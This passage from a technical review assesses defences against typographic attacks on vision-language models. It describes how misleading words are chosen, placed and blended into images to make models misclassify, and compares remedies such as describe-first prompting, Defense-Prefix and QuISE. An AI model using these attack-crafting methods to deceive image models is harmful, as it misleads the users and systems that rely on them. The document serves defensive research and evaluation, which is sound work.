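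Some of the accuracy gained under attack is therefore unrelated to the attack word. Prompt 3 recovers 68% of LLaVA-1.5's lost accuracy by the usual formula, but the gap between accuracy with and without the attack shrank by only 57%. Although the extra accuracy is useful to a user whatever its cause, the 68% figure overstates how much the prompt reduces typographic interference.

InstructBLIP shows the opposite problem. Prompt 2 narrowed its gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack by about 12 points, but more than 3 of those came from lower clean accuracy. On questions about colour, the gap fell from 27.3 to 16.6 points, mostly because clean accuracy dropped from 86.8% to 76.9%. Accuracy under attack rose only from 59.5% to 60.3%.

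How much a prompt helps also depends on the kind of question. Prompt 3 recovered 73% of InstructBLIP's lost accuracy on naming objects but only 18% on reasoning. A general description nearly always names the main object, but it may leave out a detail that a reasoning question depends on.

### When a description makes things worse

Waseda and colleagues retested the describe-first approach of Cheng and colleagues on six models, using 3,166 pictures from RIO-Bench. The models chose which of four objects was present, and the attack word named one of the wrong options. The pictures already contained ordinary writing, which the attack word never covered. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Accuracies under attack are averaged over attack words with three degrees of similarity to the real object.

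| Model | Clean | Clean, describe first | Attacked | Attacked, describe first | Recovered share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.5 | 86.1 | 73.7 | 71.4 | −12% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 92.5 | 94.6 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 96.9 | 96.6 | 65.9 | 76.1 | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.1 | 96.2 | 72.4 | 64.0 | −35% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 95.5 | 93.0 | 59.2 | 73.8 | 40% |
| SmolVLM 2B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 51.3 | 57.6 | 15% |

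The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which Cheng and colleagues had also used, benefits again, though less than before. The 7-billion-parameter version does slightly worse under attack and loses more than 7 points on clean pictures. The smaller language model may write poorer descriptions or fail to finish with a clear option letter.

Qwen3-VL's result is more worrying. It loses 8.4 points under attack, far more than chance would explain with this many pictures, but none on clean pictures. If the model had a general difficulty with long replies, its score on clean pictures would have dropped too, so the attack word is probably getting into the description.

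A simple model shows how that could happen. Let *g* be the share of replies in which the description names the real object rather than the attack word. Let *a* be the accuracy of the answers that follow such a description, and *b* the accuracy of the others. Then

$$\text{defended accuracy} = g\,a + (1-g)\,b$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that *a* is 95% and *b* is 20%. If 85% of the descriptions name the real object, defended accuracy is about 84%. If only 60% do, it is 65%. A model that scores 72% when it answers at once would therefore gain accuracy in the first case and lose it in the second. It would break even if about 69% of the descriptions named the real object.

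Including the attack word among the answer options may add to the problem, because a description that contains the word then matches one of them. When Waseda and colleagues offered no options and asked what objects were in the picture, the describe-first prompt raised all six models' scores under attack. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 29.4 to 31.8. These scores are the reply's similarity to the correct name minus its similarity to the attack word, so they are not comparable with the accuracies in the table.

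Waseda and colleagues argue that prompting can't effectively overcome a model's bias towards text because it leaves the parameters unchanged. The 83% recovery on LLaVA-1.6 suggests that their conclusion is too pessimistic for some models, but their results show that a describe-first prompt needs testing on each model before anyone relies on it.

### Combining a description with an instruction to ignore text

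Cheng and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 with the words "unaffected by typographic texts" added to their prompts. They don't make clear which version of Prompt 2 they extended. Their appendix compares the result with Prompt 2.1's gap of 24.1 points, but elsewhere they use Prompt 2.3's gap of 19.7 points to represent Prompt 2. The table includes both gaps.

| Request | Clean | Clean, with added words | Attacked | Attacked, with added words | Gap | Gap, with added words |
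|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt 1 | 88.6 | 87.10 | 57.0 | 57.08 | 31.6 | 30.10 |
| Prompt 2, if 2.1 | 93.4 | 93.01 | 69.3 | 77.32 | 24.1 | 15.69 |
| Prompt 2, if 2.3 | 92.8 | 93.01 | 73.1 | 77.32 | 19.7 | 15.69 |
| Prompt 3 | 92.3 | 91.98 | 74.0 | 78.07 | 18.2 | 13.90 |

With Prompt 1, the words narrowed the gap only by lowering clean accuracy. Average accuracy under attack didn't change, although it rose by almost 7 points on questions about colour and fell slightly on the rest. The words raised accuracy under attack by about 4 points with Prompt 3, and by 4 or 8 points with Prompt 2, depending on the baseline.

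This combination of Prompt 3 and the added words gave LLaVA-1.5 its best result, a recovered share of about 78%. It worked far better on naming objects than on reasoning. On naming objects, the gap fell from 62.2 to 11.3 points, a recovered share of 82%. On reasoning, the gap fell from 42.6 to 20.0 points, but more than 6 points of that drop came from lower clean accuracy, so the recovered share was only 38%.

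The gains are compatible with the SCAM result, where a similar sentence made little difference. SCAM's question and Prompt 1 both require an immediate answer, and the added wording did little on average in either case. It did more when LLaVA-1.5 wrote a description first, possibly because the wording then influences the description as well as the answer, for instance by making the model leave out the attack word.

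This is an inference from comparing the two studies, and neither group tested it directly. The evidence is also thin. A gain of 4 points is only slightly larger than the margin of error for the difference between two of these averages, and the two groups used different words. GPT-4V doesn't fit the pattern, because it benefited from being told to ignore the text even though Qraitem and colleagues made it reply with only a number. A stronger model may be able to follow such an instruction without writing anything first.

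A better test would use the same pictures and the same added sentence, with and without a description. The researchers could count how often the attack word appears in the descriptions. If the inference is right, the added sentence should make the attack word appear less often.

### Does the request redirect attention?

Cheng and colleagues also apply their attention-based explanation of CLIP's captions to chat models. In their account, a more informative prompt shifts the image encoder's attention from the printed word back to the object.

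They support this with heat maps of LLaVA on three example pictures. The highlighted areas lie mainly on the printed word when the request is simple, and more on the object when the request asks for a description first. A second set of maps shows how much the model draws on each word in the conversation, and in these the final answer relies heavily on words from the description the model has just written.

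This can't be true of the image encoder, which never receives the request, just as CLIP's image encoder never receives the captions. The heat maps can only show that the language model uses the same vectors differently. The encoder in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* does receive the instruction. When a picture of one object had the name of another printed on it, the instruction determined whether the encoder's vector captured the object or the word.

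The request may still redirect the language model's attention, but the accuracy figures suggest that this is a small part of the effect. Prompt 1, a request to focus on what the model can see, recovered only 8% of the lost accuracy on LLaVA-1.6 and 3% on InstructBLIP. The large gains came with a written description, which fits the second set of maps better than the first.

A model may be able to look at the attack word without being misled by it. Waseda and colleagues compared attention maps of LLaVA-1.5 before and after training it to resist attack words. In their example, a picture of a computer monitor carried the attack word "Remote Control". The original model concentrated on the word in its final layer and answered wrongly. The trained models also attended to the word in an earlier layer, but then shifted to the monitor. This evidence comes from one picture, and the change came from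 training rather than a prompt.

To test which part of the model needs to change, the same group trained small add-on modules in the image encoder, the language model or both, using attacked pictures with questions about objects and about text. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, training only the encoder raised accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 83.8%, while training only the language model raised it to 97.8%. For Qwen2.5-VL, training the encoder lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 62.3%, while training the language model raised it to 98.5%.

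So a language model can learn to answer correctly from an unchanged encoder's output. However, after this training of the language model, both models did slightly better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. They may have learned that the option printed in the picture is always wrong, which would raise their scores without improving how well they recognize the object.

Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA a more robust image encoder, and the result also suggests that the encoder is not the only cause of the problem. When tested alone, the new encoder lost only 25 points to the handwritten notes, compared with 65 for the original. But the full chat model lost 44 points with the new encoder and 42 with the original. The experiment used only one small language model and didn't tune the training settings, so a better-adapted version might have done better.

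Heat maps alone can't establish why describe-first prompts work. A more direct test would give the model an attacked picture together with its own description of the clean version. If accuracy rose almost to the clean level, the content of the description would explain most of the prompts' benefit. SCAM's paired photographs would suit this test well.

### Asking the model to inspect the image first

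When asked for a general description, a model may leave out the attack word or mistake it for an object. Inspect-first prompting means asking the model directly about the suspicious parts of the image. The main example is Artifact-Aware Prompting, from *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025).

They designed it for a broader range of attacks than wrong class names. They use "artifact" to mean any text or graphic that a model associates with a class, such as the misspelling "senors" for the class "senior", or a brown logo that makes the model more likely to answer "brown hair". A defender can't list these artifacts in advance, because many don't name the class.

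To find these artifacts, the researchers extracted about 87,000 candidates from a large collection of captioned web images. They pasted the candidates onto a few pictures from each class, kept those that most often produced the intended wrong answer, and then searched for the best position. Each artifact was about a tenth of the picture's size. Some attacks succeeded up to 90% of the time, and combinations of text and graphics came close to 100%.

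Artifact-Aware Prompting works differently for CLIP and for chat models. With CLIP, one program reads any text in the picture and another finds logos and other symbols. A captioning model then describes the symbols in neutral terms, such as "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol", and the user adds the text and descriptions to the class captions. This extends the method of mentioning the attack word in the captions to graphics, which have no words.

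With LLaVA, no extra programs are necessary. The user asks the model to describe any text or graphics that might be artifacts, and the model answers the question with that description in view. The procedure is:

1. Give the model the picture and ask it to report any suspicious text, logos or symbols.
2. Keep its report in the conversation.
3. Ask the original question.

Qraitem and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including recognising a person's age group, whether someone is smiling, and the model of an aircraft. They counted an attack as successful only if the model classified the same picture correctly with the artifact's area masked. This excludes pictures in which the artifact simply covered something important.

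The method reduced the attack success rate by up to 15%. Qraitem and colleagues don't specify whether this is in percentage points or relative to the original rate, but the difference is small for the strongest attacks. If 90% succeed without the method, about three-quarters still succeed with it either way. The recovered share can't be calculated because the results give success rates rather than accuracy.

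Text was still the most effective artifact with the method in use. Logos containing words became clearly less effective, while graphics without words were the hardest to counter. This makes sense because the model has to notice the artifact and then discount it. It can transcribe a word and recognise it as added to the scene. A plain symbol is harder to recognise as irrelevant, and a neutral description of it gives the model no reason to disregard it.

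Making the model write the attack word is also risky, because its answer then draws on a reply that contains the word. Naming the word in CLIP's captions helps, but nothing equivalent makes a chat model discount a word it has just transcribed. When Lu and colleagues later retested the method on four chat models, it corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors caused by attack words.

A prompt could combine inspection and description by asking the model to list any writing in the picture, describe the main object by its shape, colour and material, and then answer from that description alone. This would make it harder for the model to copy the attack word into the description, but the wording is untested.

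### Newer models and reasoning models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of these requests on this year's leading models or on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that instructions to ignore text, and requests to reason step by step, give only partial protection. It also mentions a study in which step-by-step reasoning gave only marginal protection against altered pixels, and an attack could make the model skip its reasoning altogether. Those attacks didn't use legible words, so the study is weak evidence about typographic attacks.

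Asking for a description first may add little for a reasoning model, which can describe the picture in its intermediate steps without being asked. An instruction to ignore text might do more, since it helped GPT-4V more than other models of its time. Both predictions are uncertain. Among the six models that Waseda and colleagues tested, a description harmed the newest, Qwen3-VL, the most.

A useful experiment would give a reasoning model the same clean and attacked pictures with each kind of request, then repeat the test with reasoning switched off. The test should include counting and reasoning questions, because strong models already resist most attacks when they only have to name an object in plain view.

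## Testing a remedy on unfamiliar text

A prompt or prefix may work well on the text its developers used and fail on other text. Someone who places a misleading label can choose its words, lettering, size and position, and ordinary signs vary just as much. A good test therefore uses text the developers did not use, and changes one property of the text at a time.

### What each remedy had met before its tests

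DP is the only text remedy that needs training, so it had the most prior exposure to the kind of text used in the tests. Azuma and Matsui's synthetic tests reused the training fonts, sizes, colours and random placement, so only the pictures and most of the words were new. Their RTA-100 photographs used handwritten tags instead of typed words. But in all their classification tests, the text was still a class name, never a sentence or text chosen to suit the picture.

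The captions that mention the writing need no training. In Cheng and colleagues' test, however, each caption contained the exact attack word in its picture, so the result doesn't show whether such captions work on unfamiliar text.

Instructions to chat models are not tied to particular attack words, but developers can still fit the wording to a test set by accident. Cheng and colleagues compared their describe-first prompts on the same pictures they used for the final scores, so chance may explain a little of the best prompt's lead. The retest by Waseda and colleagues avoided this problem by using other pictures and attack words.

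To test Artifact-Aware Prompting, the inspect-first method, Qraitem and colleagues searched for effective attacks on one set of pictures and measured how well those attacks worked on another. Using separate pictures is good practice, but the attack text was carried over from the first set to the second.

The chat model itself may also have been trained on the test photographs. Westerhoff and colleagues published SCAM online, so developers of newer models may have included it in their training data, knowingly or not. A tester who wants to rule this out has to take new photographs.

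### Lettering, size and position

SCAM has matching handwritten and typed notes, which makes it useful for testing whether a remedy works on different lettering. The typed notes are all in Roboto, a font that Azuma and Matsui didn't use to train DP. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues published a newer set, which uses an image-editing model to write text into 5,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. Azuma and Matsui trained DP on a different selection of 100 classes, so some of the objects in this set, as well as the lettering, differ from those in DP's training data.

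In their study of web artifacts, Qraitem and colleagues found that attacks weakened when they shrank the added text and graphics from a tenth of the picture's size to a fortieth and, in a separate test, when they made them up to 90% transparent. Text remained the most effective kind of artifact throughout, so a remedy should be tested on small and faint labels as well as large ones.

The findings on position seem to disagree. Qraitem and colleagues found that artifacts worked best at the top centre of the picture, where text succeeded up to 70% of the time. They suggest this is because web pictures often have headlines or watermarks there. Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) found in *SceneTAP* that text worked best close to the object the question was about. They moved a wrong answer across two pictures in steps of 10 pixels and measured how strongly LLaVA-1.5 preferred it to the right answer.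 The word "gray" had the most effect near the towel whose colour the model had to name.

Two pictures are very little evidence, but both findings may hold. Qraitem and colleagues averaged over classification tasks, while Cao and colleagues asked about a particular thing in each scene. A test should include both positions.

### Why the content matters

The choice of words can matter far more than their appearance. In their 2024 tests of chat models, Qraitem and colleagues compared random wrong class names with two stronger kinds of text. The first was the name of a similar class, chosen with the image encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses. The second was a wrong class name with a persuasive description, both generated by GPT-4V. For a picture of an old Volkswagen, GPT-4V generated the name "Audi" and a description that presented the car's old look as a modern version of an old design.

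The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over pictures of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. The answer choices for each question were the right class and the wrong classes from all the attacks.

| Model | No text | Random class | Similar class | Class with description |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4V | 72.7 | 66.0 | 38.9 | 31.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8 | 27.3 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2 | 26.8 | 20.6 | 14.9 |
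| MiniGPT4-2 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 22.4 |

GPT-4V loses less than 7 points with random class names but almost 41 with the descriptions. A test with only random names would have made the model seem fairly robust, and even a perfect remedy would have gained less than 7 points in that test.

Most of GPT-4V's extra loss of accuracy already appears with a similar class name and no description. Adding a description written for the picture lowered its accuracy further, but when Qraitem and colleagues replaced that description with one written for another picture, GPT-4V did about as well as with the class name alone. For the other models, even a description of the wrong picture was more misleading than the class name alone.

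Individual words also differ widely in how often they mislead a model. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, tried 579 one-word class names on 30,940 ImageNet pictures that a CLIP model had classified correctly. Some words misled the model on less than 5% of the pictures and others on more than 20%, counting only answers that matched the attack word. Words tended to work better when their caption vectors were closer to the picture's vector, and choosing words this way raised the success rate by 21% over random choice. Pictures that CLIP had recognised with more confidence were harder to attack. An average over random words and pictures the model recognises confidently can therefore make a model and its remedy seem safer than they are.

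The words that mislead a chat model also depend on the question. Lu and colleagues replaced the attack word in 1,810 pictures with other text and asked two models the same questions. When the new text was unrelated to the question, accuracy was close to that on clean pictures, whether or not the text suited the scene. When the text was relevant to the question, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher if the text was true of the picture than if it was false. If the question is about the colour of a cloth, for example, the name of a wrong colour is a much harder test than an unrelated word.

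Text can mislead a model without spelling out the wrong answer. In a web search, Qraitem and colleagues found "KID" for the class "child", "Retirement" for "senior" and "BING" for the aircraft maker Boeing. Such text is a useful test of any remedy that depends on a list of class names or on software that reads the writing correctly.

### Text that fits the scene

SceneTAP adds misleading text that looks as if it belongs in the picture, unlike a word pasted across the middle, which is easy to recognise as an addition. GPT-4o uses the picture, the question and the right answer to propose one to three English words that suggest a wrong answer. It also picks a plausible surface for the writing, such as a wall, a sign or a T-shirt, and an image generator then draws the words there.

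Cao and colleagues compared this with plain text in the centre of the picture. The table gives their attack success rates as percentages. These are effectively error rates, since they are above zero even without an attack.

| Questions | GPT-4o, no attack | Centre | SceneTAP | LLaVA-1.5, no attack | Centre | SceneTAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Naming objects | 0.2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 43.8 | 39.4 |
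| Visual attributes | 3.1 | 10.8 | 14.9 | 10.8 | 19.5 | 28.2 |
| Counting | 2.4 | 6.8 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 46.1 | 65.0 |
| Reasoning | 6.6 | 26.0 | 39.0 | 9.7 | 42.9 | 44.3 |
| Driving scenes (open-ended) | 47.1 | 50.9 | 73.4 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 80.0 |
| General (open-ended) | 35.6 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 27.4 | 32.6 | 55.4 |

GPT-4o names objects well in all three conditions, but on driving scenes SceneTAP raises its error rate by 26 points, compared with 4 for centred text. A test limited to naming objects would include few of the cases where GPT-4o needs a remedy.

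The planned words account for part of the difference. On open-ended questions, they misled LLaVA-1.5 more often than the baseline's wrong answers did, even when both were in the centre. Placing the words near the relevant part of the scene and blending them in made the attack stronger still. When LLaVA-1.5 had to name an object, however, plain text in the centre was slightly more effective than blended text, possibly because it covered part of the object.

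Cao and colleagues also printed their text, put it up in four real scenes and photographed the scenes. The printed text misled several models, including GPT-4o. This shows that such attacks can work in physical settings, but four cases are too few to estimate how often they do.

### The remedies on the same new text

Lu and colleagues, who developed QuISE, published the broadest retest in August 2026. They used 8,558 attacked pictures from SCAM's typed and handwritten notes, SceneTAP, and the self-generated attacks in SELF. They tested DP, inspect-first prompting, and two methods that change more than the text prompt. Dyslexify, by Hufe and colleagues, switches off the attention heads that carry written text through CLIP's image encoder. QuISE replaces suspicious writing in the picture with irrelevant words.

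Each cell under a test set gives the model's accuracy under attack, first without the remedy and then with it. All figures are percentages.

| Remedy | Model | Typed notes | Handwritten notes | SceneTAP | SELF | Overall | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DP | OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 42.9 → 63.1 | 66.3 → 79.3 | 44.0 → 58.8 | 32.3 → 47.0 | 40.5 → 55.7 | 39.3 | 3.2 |
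| Dyslexify | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 53.1 → 83.8 | 70.2 → 89.0 | 40.5 → 55.2 | 23.9 → 57.2 | 37.2 → 64.8 | 57.9 | 1.9 |
| Inspect first | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.2 → 97.5 | 89.7 → 96.6 | 71.9 → 83.3 | 17.1 → 19.0 | 46.8 → 52.0 | 18.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspect first | LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 86.8 → 88.3 | 92.9 → 86.9 | 72.3 → 79.6 | 11.3 → 14.4 | 43.8 → 46.2 | 19.9 | 13.0 |
| Inspect first | InternVL3.5 8B | 67.6 → 91.0 | 78.7 → 89.4 | 59.3 → 80.7 | 4.5 → 10.7 | 33.2 → 45.2 | 29.2 | 2.3 |
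| Inspect first | GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 → 99.7 | 99.1 → 99.7 | 86.8 → 93.4 | 54.8 → 50.8 | 72.7 → 71.9 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| QuISE | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.2 → 99.2 | 89.7 → 98.6 | 71.9 → 89.5 | 17.1 → 63.7 | 46.8 → 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
| QuISE | LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 86.8 → 98.6 | 92.9 → 98.7 | 72.3 → 92.7 | 11.3 → 54.2 | 43.8 → 73.3 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
| QuISE | InternVL3.5 8B | 67.6 → 96.0 | 78.7 → 95.6 | 59.3 → 87.3 | 4.5 → 39.2 | 33.2 → 63.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 |
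| QuISE | GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 → 99.4 | 99.1 → 99.7 | 86.8 → 92.4 | 54.8 → 76.7 | 72.7 → 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |

DP passed this test fairly well. It gained between 13.0 and 20.2 points on each set, and 15.2 overall, although its training included no handwriting, no text chosen to suit the picture and no text blended into a scene. Across all the sets, it corrected about 1,400 wrong answers and made about 110 right ones wrong, but it left more than 60% of the errors caused by the attacks uncorrected.

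The gain is smaller on handwritten notes than on typed ones, but this doesn't mean that handwriting defeats the prefix. Handwriting misled CLIP less in the first place, so there was less accuracy to recover. If clean accuracy were 100%, the recovered share would be

$$\frac{20.2}{100-42.9} \approx 0.35 \quad \text{(typed)}, \qquad \frac{13.0}{100-66.3} \approx 0.39 \quad \text{(handwritten)}.$$

Both sets have the same clean pictures, and the share is still higher for handwriting at any lower clean accuracy. So DP still works when the lettering changes, as Azuma and Matsui had argued. Lu and colleagues didn't test PAINT, so it isn't known whether DP handles the change better than PAINT does.

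Part of DP's gain on SceneTAP may come from chance rather than better recognition. CLIP scored 44.0% under attack and 58.8% with the prefix. The 1,572 pictures appear to be the ones with two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. Cancelling the word's influence would therefore raise CLIP's score towards 50% even on questions it can't answer, such as many about counting or reasoning.

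The effect of inspect-first prompting depends much more on the model and the text. It adds more than 20 points for InternVL on typed notes and on SceneTAP, but only 6.2 on SELF. LLaVA-OneVision gains slightly on typed notes but loses 6 points when the same words are handwritten, so the effect can depend on the lettering too. With GPT-4.1-mini, the prompt does as well as QuISE or slightly better on everything except SELF, where it makes the model worse. In total, it corrected roughly 370 of GPT-4.1-mini's wrong answers and made about 440 correct ones wrong.

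The model may do poorly on SELF because it repeats the misleading text in its inspection report and then relies on it. But the questions also differ. SELF takes its pictures from the five collections that Qraitem and colleagues used, in which the model has to tell apart similar cars, aircraft or pet breeds. It therefore has less visual evidence to counter the text than when it names a clock beside a sticky note. QuISE also scores much lower on SELF than on SCAM, which suggests that harder questions explain some of the difference. A cleaner test would keep the pictures and questions the same and change only the text.

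SELF supplies 4,662 of the 8,558 pictures, so it has the most influence on the overall column. Without SELF, inspect-first prompting would raise GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by about 3 points instead of lowering it by 0.8. The SCAM and SceneTAP columns are more relevant for someone who mainly expects short labels.

### Comparing gains

Readers can't use the table to rank DP against Dyslexify or the chat-model methods, because they were tested on different models. Dyslexify's larger gain may come partly from the OpenCLIP model it protects. Comparing recovery rates doesn't solve this problem, because some models' errors may be easier to correct than others'. The fair comparisons are between the same model's scores with and without a remedy, or between inspect-first prompting and QuISE on the same chat model.

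Comparing a score from one study with a baseline from another is worse, because baselines differ between studies even for the same model and photographs. DP's 63.1% on typed notes is 20.2 points above Lu and colleagues' baseline but 29.5 points above Westerhoff and colleagues' baseline.

### What remains untested

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of these remedies with attack words in languages other than English. Westerhoff and colleagues list SCAM's restriction to English as a limitation. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses pictures containing text in several languages, but to test whether models refuse harmful requests.

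Results for English text may not carry over to other scripts. *Centurio* (2025) describes models that handled text in English and other Latin-script languages but did little better than guessing with other scripts. A model that can't read a word may be unaffected by its meaning even without a remedy, but may become vulnerable if a later version learns to read it. Text that a model can't read can still affect its answers. Qraitem and colleagues cite earlier work in which Chinese characters made models answer "carton", because such characters and cartons often appear together in ImageNet.

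SCAM and SceneTAP already go beyond single words by including short phrases. But SCAM, SceneTAP and SELF each direct a picture's text towards a single wrong answer, so they don't show how a remedy performs when a picture has conflicting labels, such as "taxi" and "pen". Qraitem and colleagues combined text and graphics that favoured the same wrong class, and those combinations would be a sensible starting point for a harder test.

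There also appears to be no published test against an attacker who knows which remedy is in use and chooses the text accordingly. None of the attacks in Lu and colleagues' comparison were tailored to the remedies. Such an attacker could choose words that still mislead the model with DP in the captions, or write a label too ordinary for a model given an inspect-first prompt to flag. The published recovery rates may therefore be too high for deliberate attacks, though they may be reasonable for shop signs and price tags.

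Reasoning models also need separate tests. When Lee and colleagues asked models whether pictures were AI-generated, misleading text generally fooled them more often in reasoning mode than when they answered directly. That task differs from naming objects, but the result is a reason not to assume that more reasoning gives more protection.

### A short test protocol

The following steps would cover most of these gaps with a few hundred pictures.

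1. **Fix the remedy first.** Train the prefix or choose the wording on one set of pictures, and make no changes after seeing the test results. Keep a record of the words, fonts, sizes and positions in that set.
2. **Photograph new objects.** Make a clean copy of each picture and keep the question and answer options the same in every version.
3. **Change one property at a time.** Start with a typed wrong class name beside the object. Then try handwriting, a smaller and a larger label, a label at the top of the picture, and text blended into the scene.
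4. **Vary the content separately.** Use a random class, a similar class, a related word that is not on the class list, and a wrong class with a persuasive description. If users will meet other languages, include those and check that the model can read them.
5. **Run every version with and without the remedy**, including the clean copies. For a reasoning model, repeat this with reasoning switched off.
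6. **Attack the remedy itself.** With the remedy switched on, try many candidate texts on a small set of pictures and keep the ones that do most damage. Qraitem and colleagues needed only about ten pictures per class for their search. Then measure those texts on pictures that played no part in it.
7. **Report each kind of text on its own row**, with the clean, attacked and defended accuracies, the recovery rate and the harm rate. With 300 pictures per row, the margin of error is up to about 6 points, so smaller differences need more pictures.

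## What each remedy costs and when to use another

A remedy can make a model worse at recognising ordinary pictures, stop it from reading text the user needs, or slow it down. Researchers have tested the effect on reading less than the other two, although it is likely to matter most in practice.

### Accuracy on ordinary pictures

Azuma and Matsui measured how DP, PAINT and the projection affect CLIP's accuracy on clean pictures. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in per cent, followed by each method's change in percentage points.

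| Test set | CLIP | DP | PAINT | Projection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 62.02 | +0.46 | −0.20 | −7.64 |
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 88.64 | +0.64 | −0.16 | −8.11 |
| Pets | 87.35 | −0.13 | −2.12 | −12.34 |
| Cars | 58.72 | −1.25 | −3.42 | −18.39 |
| Flowers | 66.32 | −2.50 | −1.59 | −14.46 |
| Food | 84.14 | −0.49 | −3.63 | −29.13 |
| Aircraft | 18.99 | +0.27 | −1.26 | −5.76 |
| Textures | 44.57 | −3.93 | −1.96 | −8.29 |
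| Scenes | 61.74 | −0.33 | −0.05 | −10.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 42.98 | +0.87 | −4.78 | −5.66 |
| Average | 61.55 | −0.64 | −1.92 | −12.05 |

DP's average loss comes from textures and flowers, and its changes on the other eight datasets cancel out. The template may explain the loss on textures. Azuma and Matsui trained the prefix in front of object names, which are nouns, but their texture template, "___ texture", takes adjectives such as "striped". Flower names are nouns, so the loss on flowers must have another cause.

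Whether a loss on clean pictures is worth accepting depends on how many pictures carry an attack word. If a share *q* of them do, a remedy breaks even on overall accuracy when

$$q = \frac{\text{clean loss}}{\text{clean loss} + \text{gain under attack}}$$

Based on the average gains on the synthetic test sets, DP prevents as many errors as it causes when about 6% of the pictures carry an attack word. The figure is 11% for PAINT and 81% for the projection. Above about 18%, PAINT does better than DP. This calculation gives every error equal weight, which is wrong when the attack is deliberate, because an attacker will choose the pictures where a mistake does the most damage.

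These figures come from one trained vector, and another that Hufe and colleagues trained did worse on aircraft. Anyone who trains a new prefix should therefore measure clean accuracy on their own classes.

Describe-first prompts raised accuracy on clean images for some chat models and lowered it for others. Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on clean pictures of aircraft, food and ImageNet objects. Across 9,006 predictions by three models, it turned no correct answers into wrong ones.

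### When the writing is the answer

Many questions about pictures are about the text in them, such as the name of a shop or the dose on a medicine bottle. RIO-Bench, by Waseda and colleagues, includes such questions about the same pictures it uses to test object recognition. Ten people answered each question, and a model gets full marks if its answer matches those of at least three of them.

The table gives reading scores in per cent on pictures without an attack word. The last two columns are for models that Waseda and colleagues trained on 16,000 examples. They trained one version only on attacked pictures with questions about objects, which teaches it to ignore text. They trained the other on an equal mix of object questions and reading questions.

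| Model | No remedy | Describe first | Trained on objects only | Trained on objects and reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.5 | 46.1 | 30.3 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 54.5 | 50.5 | 15.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 84.6 | 71.4 | 80.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 84.0 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 65.5 | 70.0 | 58.5 | 81.3 |
| SmolVLM 2B | 72.3 | 71.1 | 35.4 | 68.9 |

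The describe-first prompt lowers the scores of five of the six models, including the two best at reading, which lose 12 to 13 points. Only Llama's score rises. Waseda and colleagues attribute the losses to the prompt's focus on visual aspects. The scoring may also contribute, because a long reply can contain the right word without giving the short answer that people gave.

Both kinds of training bring accuracy on questions about objects in attacked images to at least 93%, but training on objects alone badly damages the model's ability to read text. For one picture where the right answer was the word "iMac", LLaVA trained this way answered "computer monitor".

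Lu and colleagues tested reading with 500 questions from each of TextVQA and ST-VQA, two datasets about text in photographs. They report retention, the score with a remedy as a percentage of the score without it. Retention for Qwen2.5-VL with QuISE was 80.49%, so it lost about a fifth of its reading performance.

For Artifact-Aware Prompting, the inspect-first method, the QuISE paper reports retention of reading ability only as points in a chart. The paper claims that QuISE protects better than the prompt, but not that it preserves reading better. The prompt may well match or beat QuISE on reading, since it leaves the words in the picture and asks the model to report them.

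As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reading test of DP. Lu and colleagues left the CLIP methods out of their reading test because those methods can't answer open-ended questions. Hufe and colleagues used a test that would suit DP. They gave CLIP pictures of single words from the IIIT5K collection, with a list of possible words as the class names. Dyslexify lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the length of the list. On the shorter list, ViT-B's accuracy fell from about 56% to 25%.

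Defense-Prefix (DP) would probably lower the score too, but only for captions that include the prefix. Dyslexify changes the image vector itself, so no caption can recover the information about the writing that it removes.

### Making the instruction depend on the question

The instruction "ignore any text in the image" helps with questions like "What animal is this?" when the image contains a misleading label, but it is wrong for questions like "What does the sign say?" Adding it to every request is therefore a mistake in any application where users also ask about text.

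Some questions require a model to read one piece of writing and ignore another. Cheng and colleagues made pictures that contain an arithmetic problem and misleading text, so a model that ignored all the writing couldn't solve the problem. Waseda and colleagues built a similar test from ordinary photographs by adding a phrase that contradicts the text the model is asked to read, such as "Go" when the right answer is "Stop". The added phrase lowered Qwen2.5-VL's reading score from 84.6% to 78.1%, and the describe-first prompt lowered it further, to 68.4%. The model trained on both kinds of question scored 85.3%.

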